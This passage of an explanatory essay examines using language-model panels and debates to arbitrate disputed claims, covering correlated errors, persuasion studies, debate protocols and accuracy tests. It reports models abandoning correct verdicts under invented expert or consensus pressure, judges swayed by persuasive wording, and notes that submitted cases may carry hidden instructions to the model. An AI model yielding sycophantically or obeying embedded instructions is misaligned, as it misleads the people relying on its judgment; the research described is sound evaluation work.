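The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, but independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and having the models reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. Some of these apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the answer key was set by popular vote. But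 Kohli found a similar number of effective votes on a task with settled answers.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. The three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini at the top. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity can disappoint. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

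*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two arbiters each accept 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 9% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that to 16.6%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 14.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and between model families, respectively, when they read verdicts from the models' internal activity. Choosing the second arbiter from a different family therefore helps a little, but the gain can disappear if that model is less accurate. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

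Legal questions and forecasts show similar problems:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, although that range comes from other research.
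- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same maths problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. No vote can rescue a question that every member gets wrong.

More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a panel of them may not cancel out the mistakes that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer.

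There is still a good case for using a panel, because comparing it with the best single model assumes that someone knows which model is best, and in a contested dispute nobody does. Kohli's nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear improvement on picking one at random. A panel also protects against picking an unusually bad model.

### Five models on 1,000 real claims

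Most of those tests used exam-style questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) used claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform. Kosta Jordanov is chief executive of Lenz, which has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough. Five models with web search rated 1,000 claims as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false, and all five gave a usable rating for 997 of them.

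The five models gave the same rating to 37% of the claims. On another 40% they differed by one step, such as "true" against "mostly true". On the remaining 23% at least two models were two or more steps apart, and on 34 claims, about 3% of the total, one model answered "true" and another "false". Pairs of models gave the same rating between 49% and 76% of the time.

The study has no correct answers to check the ratings against, so it measures disagreement, not accuracy. Jordanov and colleagues argue that disagreement still sets a minimum for error, because only one of the five ratings can be the best. This is convincing when one model rates a claim "true" and another rates it "false", but much less so when they choose neighbouring ratings, where the boundary is partly a matter of taste. Each model rated each claim only once, so the figures include some variation that would also appear if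 the same model rated the same claim twice.

The models' stated confidence helped predict disagreement, but only when the researchers looked at the whole panel. Three-quarters of all answers had a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. When every model was that confident, ratings differed by two or more steps on only 3% of claims, compared with 54% when the least confident model gave 6 or lower. A screenshot of one very confident answer is therefore weak evidence that other models would agree.

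### Reading a panel's verdict

Agreement shows that a verdict is not a quirk of one model. It is also some evidence that the verdict is right, since Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when unanimous and 63.1% otherwise. But those rates come from questions with an answer key. On a contested dispute, the models could all agree only because they share a political leaning or have learned the same conventional view. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that models from different companies make the same confident errors more often than chance would predict.

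Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that can expose some shared errors without an answer key. The claimant would ask each model whether the statement "The congestion charge reduced deaths" is true, and separately whether "The congestion charge did not reduce deaths" is true. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. In tests, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. It cannot catch a shared error when the models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

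Disagreement is often easier to interpret than agreement. It shows that the verdict depends on which model the claimant asked, and the models' reasons may show why. Two models may agree about the evidence and differ only over the standard of proof, so the disputants can argue about that standard instead of the evidence. Reporting only a three-to-two vote would hide this.

Choosing the panel's members also gives the claimant a way to influence the verdict. Nine models can form 84 panels of three. If only three of the nine favour the claimant, 19 of those panels still produce a majority for the claim, and one of the 19 is unanimous. A claimant who tries all nine models and then publishes the unanimous panel's verdict can truthfully report that three leading models agreed.

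Even an honestly chosen panel has leanings, which depend on its members. In the Kleros cases, a majority vote of ChatGPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would have ruled for the customer between four and seven times, compared with 14 for Opus 4.7 alone. The other two models, which were stricter, would have outvoted it, and the panel would have followed their view of the burden of proof. Pairing models with opposite leanings can prevent this but doesn't necessarily produce a better-informed verdict. Convovo's Grok and GPT would have cancelled each other out on a three-member panel in more than nine races out of ten, leaving the third model to decide alone.

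## Can the disputants argue or press the model into a ruling?

Robin Hanson's format for policy debates, published on Overcoming Bias, lets the disputants argue with the arbiter at length. Two debaters agree on a claim and on a model to judge it. The debaters and the model each write an opening position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. In each of three rounds, the debaters submit their cases by a deadline, and the model replies with its own analysis and a new position. Its third reply is the verdict. A case can run to about 2,000 words and should cite expert sources. The debaters may also agree beforehand on a standard, such as economic efficiency, to avoid arguing about it.

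Hanson wants the debaters to change the model's answer. He thinks conventional opinion on many policies conflicts with details that experts know. A model asked a simple question will usually repeat the conventional opinion, even though it has also learned the details, because it doesn't account for the conflict until someone points it out. In the congestion-charge dispute, the model might first answer that fewer cars mean fewer deaths, and the opponent might point out that emptier roads let drivers go faster. Hanson expects three rounds to be enough, since the debaters need only cite standard findings.

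One reader of Overcoming Bias predicted that whoever goes last will have a major advantage, because models are quick to agree with the last thing they read. Another expected a game of "magic phrases", in which wording would matter more than substance. The first problem remains open, because Hanson doesn't specify in his draft whether debaters can read each other's cases before the deadline. If they can, both have a reason to wait until the last minute.

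### Objecting after the ruling

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta measured how easily a user can talk a model out of a verdict. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI judged short texts. They decided, for example, whether a chatbot's reply was safe, whether a statement was toxic, or whether a person or a machine had written a passage. The researchers asked for each verdict both as a yes or no and on a five-point scale, which made 14 tasks in all. They then objected to the verdict up to ten times, at one of six levels of pressure:

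- mild doubt ("Are you sure about that assessment?");
- a counterargument;
- a counterargument attributed to an expert with 15 years of experience;
- three counterarguments attributed to independent reviewers, all of whom had supposedly reached the opposite verdict;
- a mixture of the four above;
- objections from another model, which read the conversation and attacked whatever reasons the judge had just given.

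The researchers invented the expert and the reviewers. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed, averaged over models and tasks. On the five-point scale, a change usually means a move of at least two points.

| Pressure | Yes/no, after one objection | Yes/no, after ten | Five-point scale, after one | Five-point scale, after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14% | 27% | 0.5% | 12% |
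| Counterargument | 19% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| Invented expert | 22% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Invented consensus | 32% | 44% | 22% | 40% |
| Mixture | 22% | 37% | 9% | 24% |
| Adaptive persuader | 31% | 55% | 10% | 45% |

The paper's headline figures are higher. Verdicts changed in 2–9% of cases after trivial changes, such as a repeated request or a random string in the prompt, in 25–71% after fixed objections, and in 62–91% against the adaptive persuader. The 25–71% range matches the yes/no results for the invented consensus, the most effective fixed objection. A plain counterargument changed 14–44% of yes/no verdicts, depending on the task. In the 62–91% range, a verdict counts as changed if at least one of three persuaders succeeded. A single persuader changed about half of the verdicts.

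On tasks with an answer key, most of the changes moved away from the correct label: 56–63% under the first five kinds of pressure and 70% under the adaptive persuader. This doesn't prove that correct verdicts were easier to overturn than wrong ones. If a judge starts out right in 70% of cases and objections change its verdicts at random, 70% of the changes will still be from right to wrong. Accuracy falls either way. If half of all yes/no verdicts change and 70% of those changes are mistakes, it falls by 20 percentage points.

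A model that gives the same verdict on every rerun can still change it when someone objects. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts under trivial changes, the lowest rate of the nine models, but 44% under sustained pressure. Disagreement among the nine models' first verdicts was a better sign that a verdict would change than disagreement among one model's reruns. In one of the safety datasets, verdicts also changed at least ten percentage points more often where human labellers had disagreed. Verdicts on contested disputes are therefore probably among the easiest to overturn.

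The design probably raised the rates in two ways. First, the researchers mostly chose cases they expected judges to find uncertain. On an unfiltered sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by each of the first five kinds of pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the adaptive persuader was as effective as before. Second, six of the nine models ran with reasoning switched off. The three that reasoned before answering kept their original verdicts about 80% of the time, averaged over tasks and levels of pressure, compared with 42–70% for the other six. Grok 4.1 kept 65% without reasoning, and its reasoning version kept 81%. The study also didn't compare the models with people, who might give way just as often.

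### Arguing before the ruling

In a debate, the model reads both cases before it rules. AI-safety researchers have studied this arrangement as a way for people or weaker models to check the work of stronger models. They hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had two copies of GPT-4o argue for and against factual claims about COVID-19 over three rounds, with sources to cite. They compared this with a single copy arguing for one answer, which was wrong half the time. After a debate, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the claims correctly, and human judges did about equally well. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judged 70.7% correctly, 19 percentage points more than after hearing the single adviser. GPT-4o did best, at 78.5%, when the researchers told it to judge as a person with a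 particular background and set of beliefs and showed the debaters that description. The researchers also tested model judges on climate claims to check whether the findings extended beyond COVID-19.

The 19-point gap shows that two-sided argument is better than one-sided. A claimant who pastes only their own case into a chatbot recreates the single-adviser setup. But the comparison doesn't show that debate is better than asking the question with no arguments.

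Elasky and Nakasako made that comparison on programming tasks and visual puzzles, and found that debate mostly failed to improve verdicts. Their judges were small models that assessed solutions from somewhat stronger ones. The solutions came with a debate, an unanswered defence, or no arguments. Verdicts were less accurate after a debate than after an unanswered defence in 11 of 16 comparisons, and more accurate in only one. In nearly every case, judges did at least as well with the solutions alone as with either format.

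Debate reduced the judge's accuracy most when both debaters were wrong. On such programming tasks, GPT-5-nano gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after two separate defences. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident opponents answer each other's objections, the judge tends to conclude that one of them must be right. This could easily happen in the congestion-charge dispute, where one side may say that the charge saved eight lives and the other that it saved none, and the arbiter needs to be able to reject both claims.

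The two researchers later got better results with stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and a second endorse or criticise it. In three of five pairings of debaters and judge, the judge did better than it did after an unanswered defence. The same team's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated in June 2026, adds maths problems and reports gains in five of eight pairings. For example, when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated visual puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash judged, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points.

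Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of merely summarising them. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from debate in either the earlier or the later experiments. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rebuttals.

One commenter, Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. A critic that may agree is informative because it sometimes does. The opponent in the congestion-charge dispute will never agree, so the arbiter learns nothing from the fact that the opponent objects and has to examine the objection itself. The arbiter can check the sum if the opponent produces the national report on falling traffic deaths, but has nothing to check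 if the opponent says only that experts doubt the charge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a closer match to a real dispute in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had to defend opposite statements about little-known technologies, writing simultaneously in each of three turns, with at most 100 words per turn. The judges answered first without help and again after the debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Fair rules therefore don't guarantee a better verdict, and a weak arbiter may do worse after reading two good arguments than after reading none.

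### Why an objection is not a debate

Models give way easily to objections, yet some judge debates well. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared the two situations directly. The researchers paired eight models' answers to multiple-choice questions with conflicting answers from other models. One answer in each pair was right, and in about half the pairs it was the original. Each model then saw the conflicting answer either alongside its own or as an objection from the user.

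The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column is the likelihood ratio of the model's agreement with the opposing answer.

| How the opposing answer arrived | Adopted when right | Adopted when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 56% | 31% | 1.79 |
| As an objection, with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 1.47 |
| As an objection, with no reasons and a formal request to assess it | 32% | 16% | 1.93 |
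| As an objection, "The answer should be …" | 93% | 76% | 1.23 |

The arguments in the first two rows are the same, but seven of the eight models accepted them more often when they came from a user. The challenges in the last two rows give no reasons, and their success differed enormously with tone. A flat assertion succeeded far more often than a full argument, so a model's agreement with a flat assertion is very weak evidence. The tests used older models and questions with settled answers, so the exact rates won't carry over to a current chatbot and a contested dispute.

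Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's claim even when it contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, the study uses only questions that the model has been shown to answer correctly. Nobody can apply that test to the congestion charge, so when the arbiter changes its ruling after an objection, a reader can't tell whether the change came from the content of the objection or from deference to the user.

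Objections would distort verdicts even if models weren't sycophantic, because claimants object only when they lose. Take the earlier example arbiter, which rules for 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and suppose that persistent objections overturn half of the unfavourable rulings in both cases. The claimant then wins 85% of the time when the claim is true (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 65% of the time when it is false (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). The likelihood ratio of a favourable verdict falls from 2.33 to 1.31. In a debate, both sides write their arguments before the ruling, so neither can argue only against rulings it dislikes.

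### Rules for submissions

Each side should write its own case, because a claimant who asks a chatbot to draft both may unintentionally make the contest uneven. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and other subjective questions before a model judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already favoured.

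Both sides' cases should have the same length limit. The models Kim and Khashabi tested accepted a formally worded objection 24% of the time when it came with no reasoning, 43% with half of the reasoning and 56% with all of it. Even flawed reasoning made them more likely to accept it. A side with more space can therefore win by writing more. The limit must still leave room for a reply, since correcting a one-sentence misleading claim may take a paragraph. Hanson's 2,000 words suit a policy dispute better than the 100 words per turn in the technology debates.

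The two sides should submit at the same time, without seeing each other's text, because no fixed speaking order is reliably fair. Hanson's reader was right to worry about the last word, since in the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, taking turns favoured the second debater, whose final argument the first could not answer. Speaking first can also help. In *When Order Matters* (2026), where three models reached a joint decision without a separate judge, the strongest model had 21 percentage points more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that early statements leaned towards the party whose speaker had opened, although the difference had faded by the end. Sealed submissions also let the arbiter read the cases in both orders, which makes no sense when one case replies to the other.

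It is less clear whether the sides should get a second turn. In an early study with model judges, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), extra rounds did not help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debates to train models, an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weak. One sealed reply each seems a sensible compromise for the congestion-charge dispute, because it lets each side correct a false statement and adds little work.

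The arbiter should not know who wrote which case or which side is asking. *DLawBench* (2026) found that models giving legal advice can start from the client's version of events and then build legal support for it. "Side A" and "Side B" are therefore better labels than "me" and "my opponent". The cases should also leave out credentials and claims about who else agrees, unless the arbiter can read the work behind them. In *Jagged Judges*, three invented reviewers moved verdicts more than a plain argument did, and "three other chatbots agree with me" is the same kind of pressure.

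A model can still recognize its own writing after names are removed. When Claude Opus 4.6 tried to change verdicts through argument, it succeeded with 70% of its own and 47% of those by other companies' models, while the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 changed 19% of its own. If the disputants draft their cases with chatbots, they should choose an arbiter that neither of them used.

None of this stops the better writer from winning with "magic phrases". *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions to maths problems, and all 14 model judges were susceptible, often giving the solutions inflated scores. Changing the prompt only partly helped. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that devices such as jargon and fallacies also swayed human judges, moving them 8.6 percentage points towards the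 side that used them. A third party could rewrite both cases in the same plain style, but would then have some influence over the result.

The ruling should come from a new session with no earlier messages, stored notes or user profile. Kim and Khashabi similarly advise users who want to correct a model to start again and present the disagreement as a comparison. Submitted text can also contain instructions to the model instead of arguments, so someone should read both cases before the model does.

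If a panel decides, its members should normally vote before they see one another's views. Carro and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and made them agree on an answer, which lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Members in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models. A varied panel might therefore vote, discuss the case and vote again.

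Disputants should be able to appeal a ruling, because about two in five of the changes that fixed objections produced in *Jagged Judges* were corrections. But an appeal should have to identify a specific error or add new evidence, not just repeat earlier arguments. For example, the congestion-charge opponent could appeal after finding the national report, but not by asking "Are you sure?" The other side should then get a chance to respond, and a new session should rule on the complete file.

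## How can accuracy be checked when the truth is disputed?

People most want an arbiter for disputes that have no established answer, so testers can't just count its mistakes on those disputes. Instead, they have to use substitutes for an established answer, such as old disputes that later evidence settled, the opinions of human judges, and invented cases with a known answer. These tests can expose a bad arbiter, but they can't prove that a particular verdict on a contested dispute is right.

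### Disputes that later evidence settled

A tester can take an old controversy, give the arbiter only the documents that existed before the answer came out, and compare its verdict with what happened. Some legal questions can be tested this way. In New York, judges deciding on bail are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will flee, and later events show who did. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study in which a statistical model predicted flight much better than judges did, and could have cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. They add that few important disputes depend on a single measurable outcome.

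Science offers more cases, because researchers sometimes repeat a published experiment with new participants and fail to find the original effect. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models play the participants in 14 such experiments, nine of which had replicated, and checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best model scored 77% on F1, a measure that penalises both false positives and missed positives. But if "replicated" counts as the positive answer, predicting that all 14 studies would replicate scores 78%. The result is therefore very weak evidence that models can recognise a false finding.

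A larger project had models reanalyse the original data from 180 published studies. According to *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), the models produced a usable estimate for 169 of them and reached the published conclusion in 80% of those. Among the studies that human researchers had also reanalysed, the models reached the published conclusion 95% of the time and the humans 83%. This suggests that models can analyse data competently, but the project scored them against the original papers' conclusions, so a model that reproduced a false finding would be marked correct.

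### When the answer leaks into the test

An arbiter may do well on old disputes because it has already read how they ended. Suppose a model remembers the outcome of 40% of the test disputes and judges the rest correctly 60% of the time. It will score 76%, but only the 60% figure is evidence of how well it would judge a new dispute, such as the congestion-charge claimant's.

Using disputes that ended after the model's training removes this problem, but answers can still leak in other ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", from a test whose questions had all been resolved by January 2024. The answer had to be yes, since nobody could have confirmed a no until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that test could be answered this way without any forecasting, as could at least 10% in another. Web search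 can also leak answers. One search limited to older pages returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

Testers can look for signs that a model has memorized the answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a mock lawsuit from 2017–18, when Kansas still capped damages for pain and suffering. The state's supreme court struck down the cap in 2019. GPT-5 wrote that Kansas had a cap, matching the case file, and it could not continue the court's decision from its opening lines or fill in missing words. When the researchers asked who had created the case, it named the wrong scholar several times. These results make word-for-word memorization unlikely, but a model can learn the gist of an answer without being able to reproduce the source.

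*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead measures the leak and adjusts the score. A tester can also use a model that finished training before the answer came out, but this tests an older model than the one people now consult. The cleanest method is to record verdicts on open disputes and wait for them to be resolved, which may take years.

### Agreement with human judges

If no later evidence settles a dispute, a tester can compare the arbiter's judgments with people's. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches for debates on topics such as raising fuel tax. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. GPT-4.1's ranking of the speeches was closest to the average human ranking, with a correlation of 0.66, where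 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Combining the 15 strongest models also gave 0.66, no better than GPT-4.1 alone.

The models agreed with people more closely on rankings than on scores. Qwen 2.5 72B gave speeches by expert human debaters about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a much older model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Qwen may have been the better judge here, since one GPT-2 speech argues that the people now in power are very different from the people now in power. A test of agreement with people would still count the low score as an error.

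The raters also judged only whether a speech was a good opening for its side, whereas an arbiter has to decide whether the fuel tax should rise. A model that matches the raters may be good at recognising a strong case for the congestion charge and still be unable to determine whether the charge saved lives.

A model's agreement with people on one task is weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with people on 20 sets of language judgments. On tasks that required choosing a category, GPT-4o's agreement with people averaged 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from below zero on some tasks to 0.84 on one. On tasks with graded scores, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts, which is a bad sign for disputes that depend on technical knowledge. Bavaresco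 and colleagues also warn that models and people may agree only because they share a bias.

### Should a model match judges who were swayed by sympathy?

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. Each judge saw either a precedent that supported the conviction or one that opposed it. The commander had either expressed regret and worked for reconciliation, or shown no remorse and mocked the tribunal, a difference the researchers considered legally irrelevant.

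Thirty-one judges decided the case, and 91 law students did so later. Posner and Saran then gave GPT-4o each of the four versions 25 times, using summaries of the two longest documents. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
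| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Opposes conviction | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Opposes conviction | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o and the judges differed mainly in the first row, where the law favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. Only about eight judges decided each version, so their percentages are rough. GPT-4o upheld the conviction less often when precedent opposed it, but still did so in 76% of those runs, so it followed precedent less closely than the researchers' label "formalist" might suggest.

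Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o's rate differed from the judges' by 21 percentage points and from the students' by 11. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other models and temperatures, the results of 12 of 14 tests were also closer to the students' than to the judges'.

They see this as a clue that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, because few people think students are better judges. Posner asked in a lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, whether anyone would want law students as judges. On this view, experienced judges know when applying a rule strictly would cause an injustice, while models have learned only the official account of how judges decide.

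The argument assumes that professionals are better at every part of the job, but students could be much worse at running a trial and still be better at ignoring a defendant's personality. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, so the prosecution could not have answered the consideration that may have decided the case. Sympathy might be partly relevant, though. Posner and Saran note that a judge could take remorse as a sign that the defendant lacked criminal intent. They conclude that no objective standard shows who decided better.

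A model can also match human judges more closely by getting worse. When the researchers told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, its average gap with the judges shrank from 21 to 18 points because it stopped responding to precedent. Sympathy still had no significant effect. Resembling judges more than students doesn't show that a model is good either. At one temperature, GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges than to the students, even though it tended to rule *against* the precedent it was given.

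### Planted cases

A tester can also write a case with a known answer. In the congestion-charge dispute, the tester could change the file so that the 42 deaths after the charge cover only ten months. A careful arbiter should notice that this is a rate of about 50 a year, so the apparent fall disappears.

The tester also needs to run the version without the mistake. If an arbiter reports a serious error in 18 of 20 flawed files and in 12 of 20 files without the mistake, an error report is only 1.5 times as likely for a flawed file as for a correct one (a likelihood ratio of 1.5).

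Planted cases are already a common check on human raters. The data behind *Debatable Intelligence* originally included 78 deliberately weak speeches to expose careless raters. Sternlicht and colleagues left these out when they tested the models.

The mock lawsuit in *Silicon Formalism* is a more elaborate example. A woman injured in a car crash was owed $750,000 for harms such as pain and suffering, but Kansas law would have capped this at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to mean the state where both parties lived. The designers could therefore change the correct answer by varying the court and the place of the accident.

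The 61 federal judges in the original experiment gave the designers' answer 52% of the time, while GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs. Telling GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment made no difference. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both parties lived. That was right in all the South Dakota cases but none of the Wyoming ones, so GPT-4.1 would have had a perfect score on a test that used only South Dakota cases.

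The designers also swapped the parties' traits, making the injured woman more sympathetic in some versions and the driver more sympathetic in others. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 significantly favoured the more sympathetic party. But the judges gave the designers' answer only about half the time, which shows that an arbiter can pass a swap test without being accurate.

A claimant can run a similar test by reversing the figures, so that deaths rise from 42 to 50 after the charge begins. An even-handed arbiter should require as much evidence to blame the charge for the rise as to credit it with the fall. If the arbiter attributes the fall to the charge but the rise to chance, it is biased in favor of the charge.

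The answer to a planted case is only as reliable as the designer's judgment. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has one correct result, since it lets courts weigh several connections to each state. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be legitimate discretion. The judges also seemed to dislike the cap, since 31% of them applied it when 46% should have under the designed answers. But discretion can't explain all the errors, because Wyoming's clear rule required the cap when the accident was in Kansas, and only a third of judges applied it there when the injured woman was the sympathetic party.

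Tests with planted flaws also cover only the mistakes that someone thought to plant. An arbiter that catches the ten-month error may still miss the national report showing that deaths fell everywhere.

### Calibration

If an arbiter gives probabilities, a tester can check its *calibration*, which means whether claims it rates 80% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time. Suppose an arbiter scores 200 claims before anyone knows the answers, with these results:

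| Arbiter's score | Claims | Turned out true | Share true | Likelihood ratio of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 2.56 |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 1.49 |
| 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 0.88 |
| 30% | 50 | 18 | 36% | 0.36 |

This arbiter is overconfident at the top of the scale. Claims it rated 90% likely turned out to be true 80% of the time, and those it rated 80% likely turned out to be true 70% of the time. But each row has only 50 claims. Even if the arbiter were perfectly calibrated, there would be about a 6% chance that 35 or fewer of the 50 claims it rated 80% likely would turn out to be true.

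In the test, 70% of the claims that the arbiter scored at 80% were true. A reader should not replace 80% with 70%, though, because that figure depends on the mix of claims in the test, 61% of which were true. The likelihood ratio does not depend on this mix. The arbiter gave a score of 80% to 35 of the 122 true claims (29%) and 15 of the 78 false ones (19%), a ratio of 1.49. Someone who gave the claim about the congestion charge a 50% chance of being true before seeing a score of 80% should therefore move to 60%. A score of 60% from the arbiter is slight evidence *against* a claim, since it gives that score to a larger share of false claims than of true ones.

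An arbiter can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. If 61% of 200 claims were true, an arbiter that gave every claim a 61% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated. Testers therefore also need to check whether true claims get higher scores than false ones.

### From settled disputes to contested ones

All these tests use cases with an answer or a human benchmark, and an arbiter may do worse on contested disputes. Disputes often get settled because the evidence was strong or a clear test existed. Suppose an arbiter is right in 90% of easy disputes and 55% of hard ones. It will score 83% on a test where 80% of the settled disputes are easy, but it will be right in only 62% of contested disputes if 20% of those are easy. Assuming it does equally well on true and false claims, the likelihood ratio of its verdict falls from 4.9 to 1.6.

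A tester can check for this problem by grouping the old disputes by how divided experts were at the time. If accuracy falls from 90% where nearly all experts agreed to 55% where they split evenly, the overall average is a poor guide to the arbiter's accuracy on the congestion charge. If accuracy stays high, the arbiter deserves more trust, though the most divisive disputes may never have been settled and so may be missing from the test.

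Sorting doesn't help when people disagree about the standard, because an arbiter can be right about every fact and still apply a standard that one side has good reason to reject. An arbiter's record on old factual claims can't show which burden of proof the congestion-charge claimant should have to meet. South Dakota's standard raises the same difficulty, since two competent judges could weigh the connections to each state differently.

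### Untested models and untested people

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have adopted model judges faster than they have tested them. Most studies have examined reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) and not validity (whether the measurements capture what they should). When researchers address validity, they usually show that a model's scores correlate with human ratings and assume that those ratings are sound.

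Chehbouni and colleagues question that assumption with an example from SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries. Its human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether sentences were grammatical and well written. Of three papers that used the collection to test model judges, one gave the model no definition of fluency and another used its own, and their scales ranged from three points to a hundred. A high correlation between the model's scores and the human scores would show that they rise and fall together, but not that either measures fluency. The problem is probably worse for disputes, since "fluent" is much easier to define than "the charge worked".

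Defenders of AI arbiters can reply that hardly anyone tests human arbiters. Real judges rarely agree to take part in experiments, and the results can be embarrassing when they do. In the war-crimes case, three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their ruling, while Posner and Saran found no such mismatch in GPT-4o's 100 rulings. Even the law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn were wrong about how judges decide. They expected precedent to matter more than the defendant's character, but precedent had no detectable effect.

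The reply is a good argument for comparing models with real human performance instead of perfection, though both experiments gave judges less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult. It doesn't justify using an untested model, especially since models are much easier to test than people. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on more than three times as many cases as there were judges in the original experiment, and someone with a file of old disputes could test a chatbot on them before relying on its verdict.

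## What does committing to the procedure in advance protect against?

A claimant who commits to a procedure before running it can no longer pick a verdict after seeing it. This protects readers from hidden reruns, reworded questions and unreported defeats, but only if the claimant could not have known how the procedure would turn out. Scientists usually can't know an experiment's result in advance, but a claimant using a chatbot often can, because anyone can try a chatbot in private first.

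### Preregistration in science

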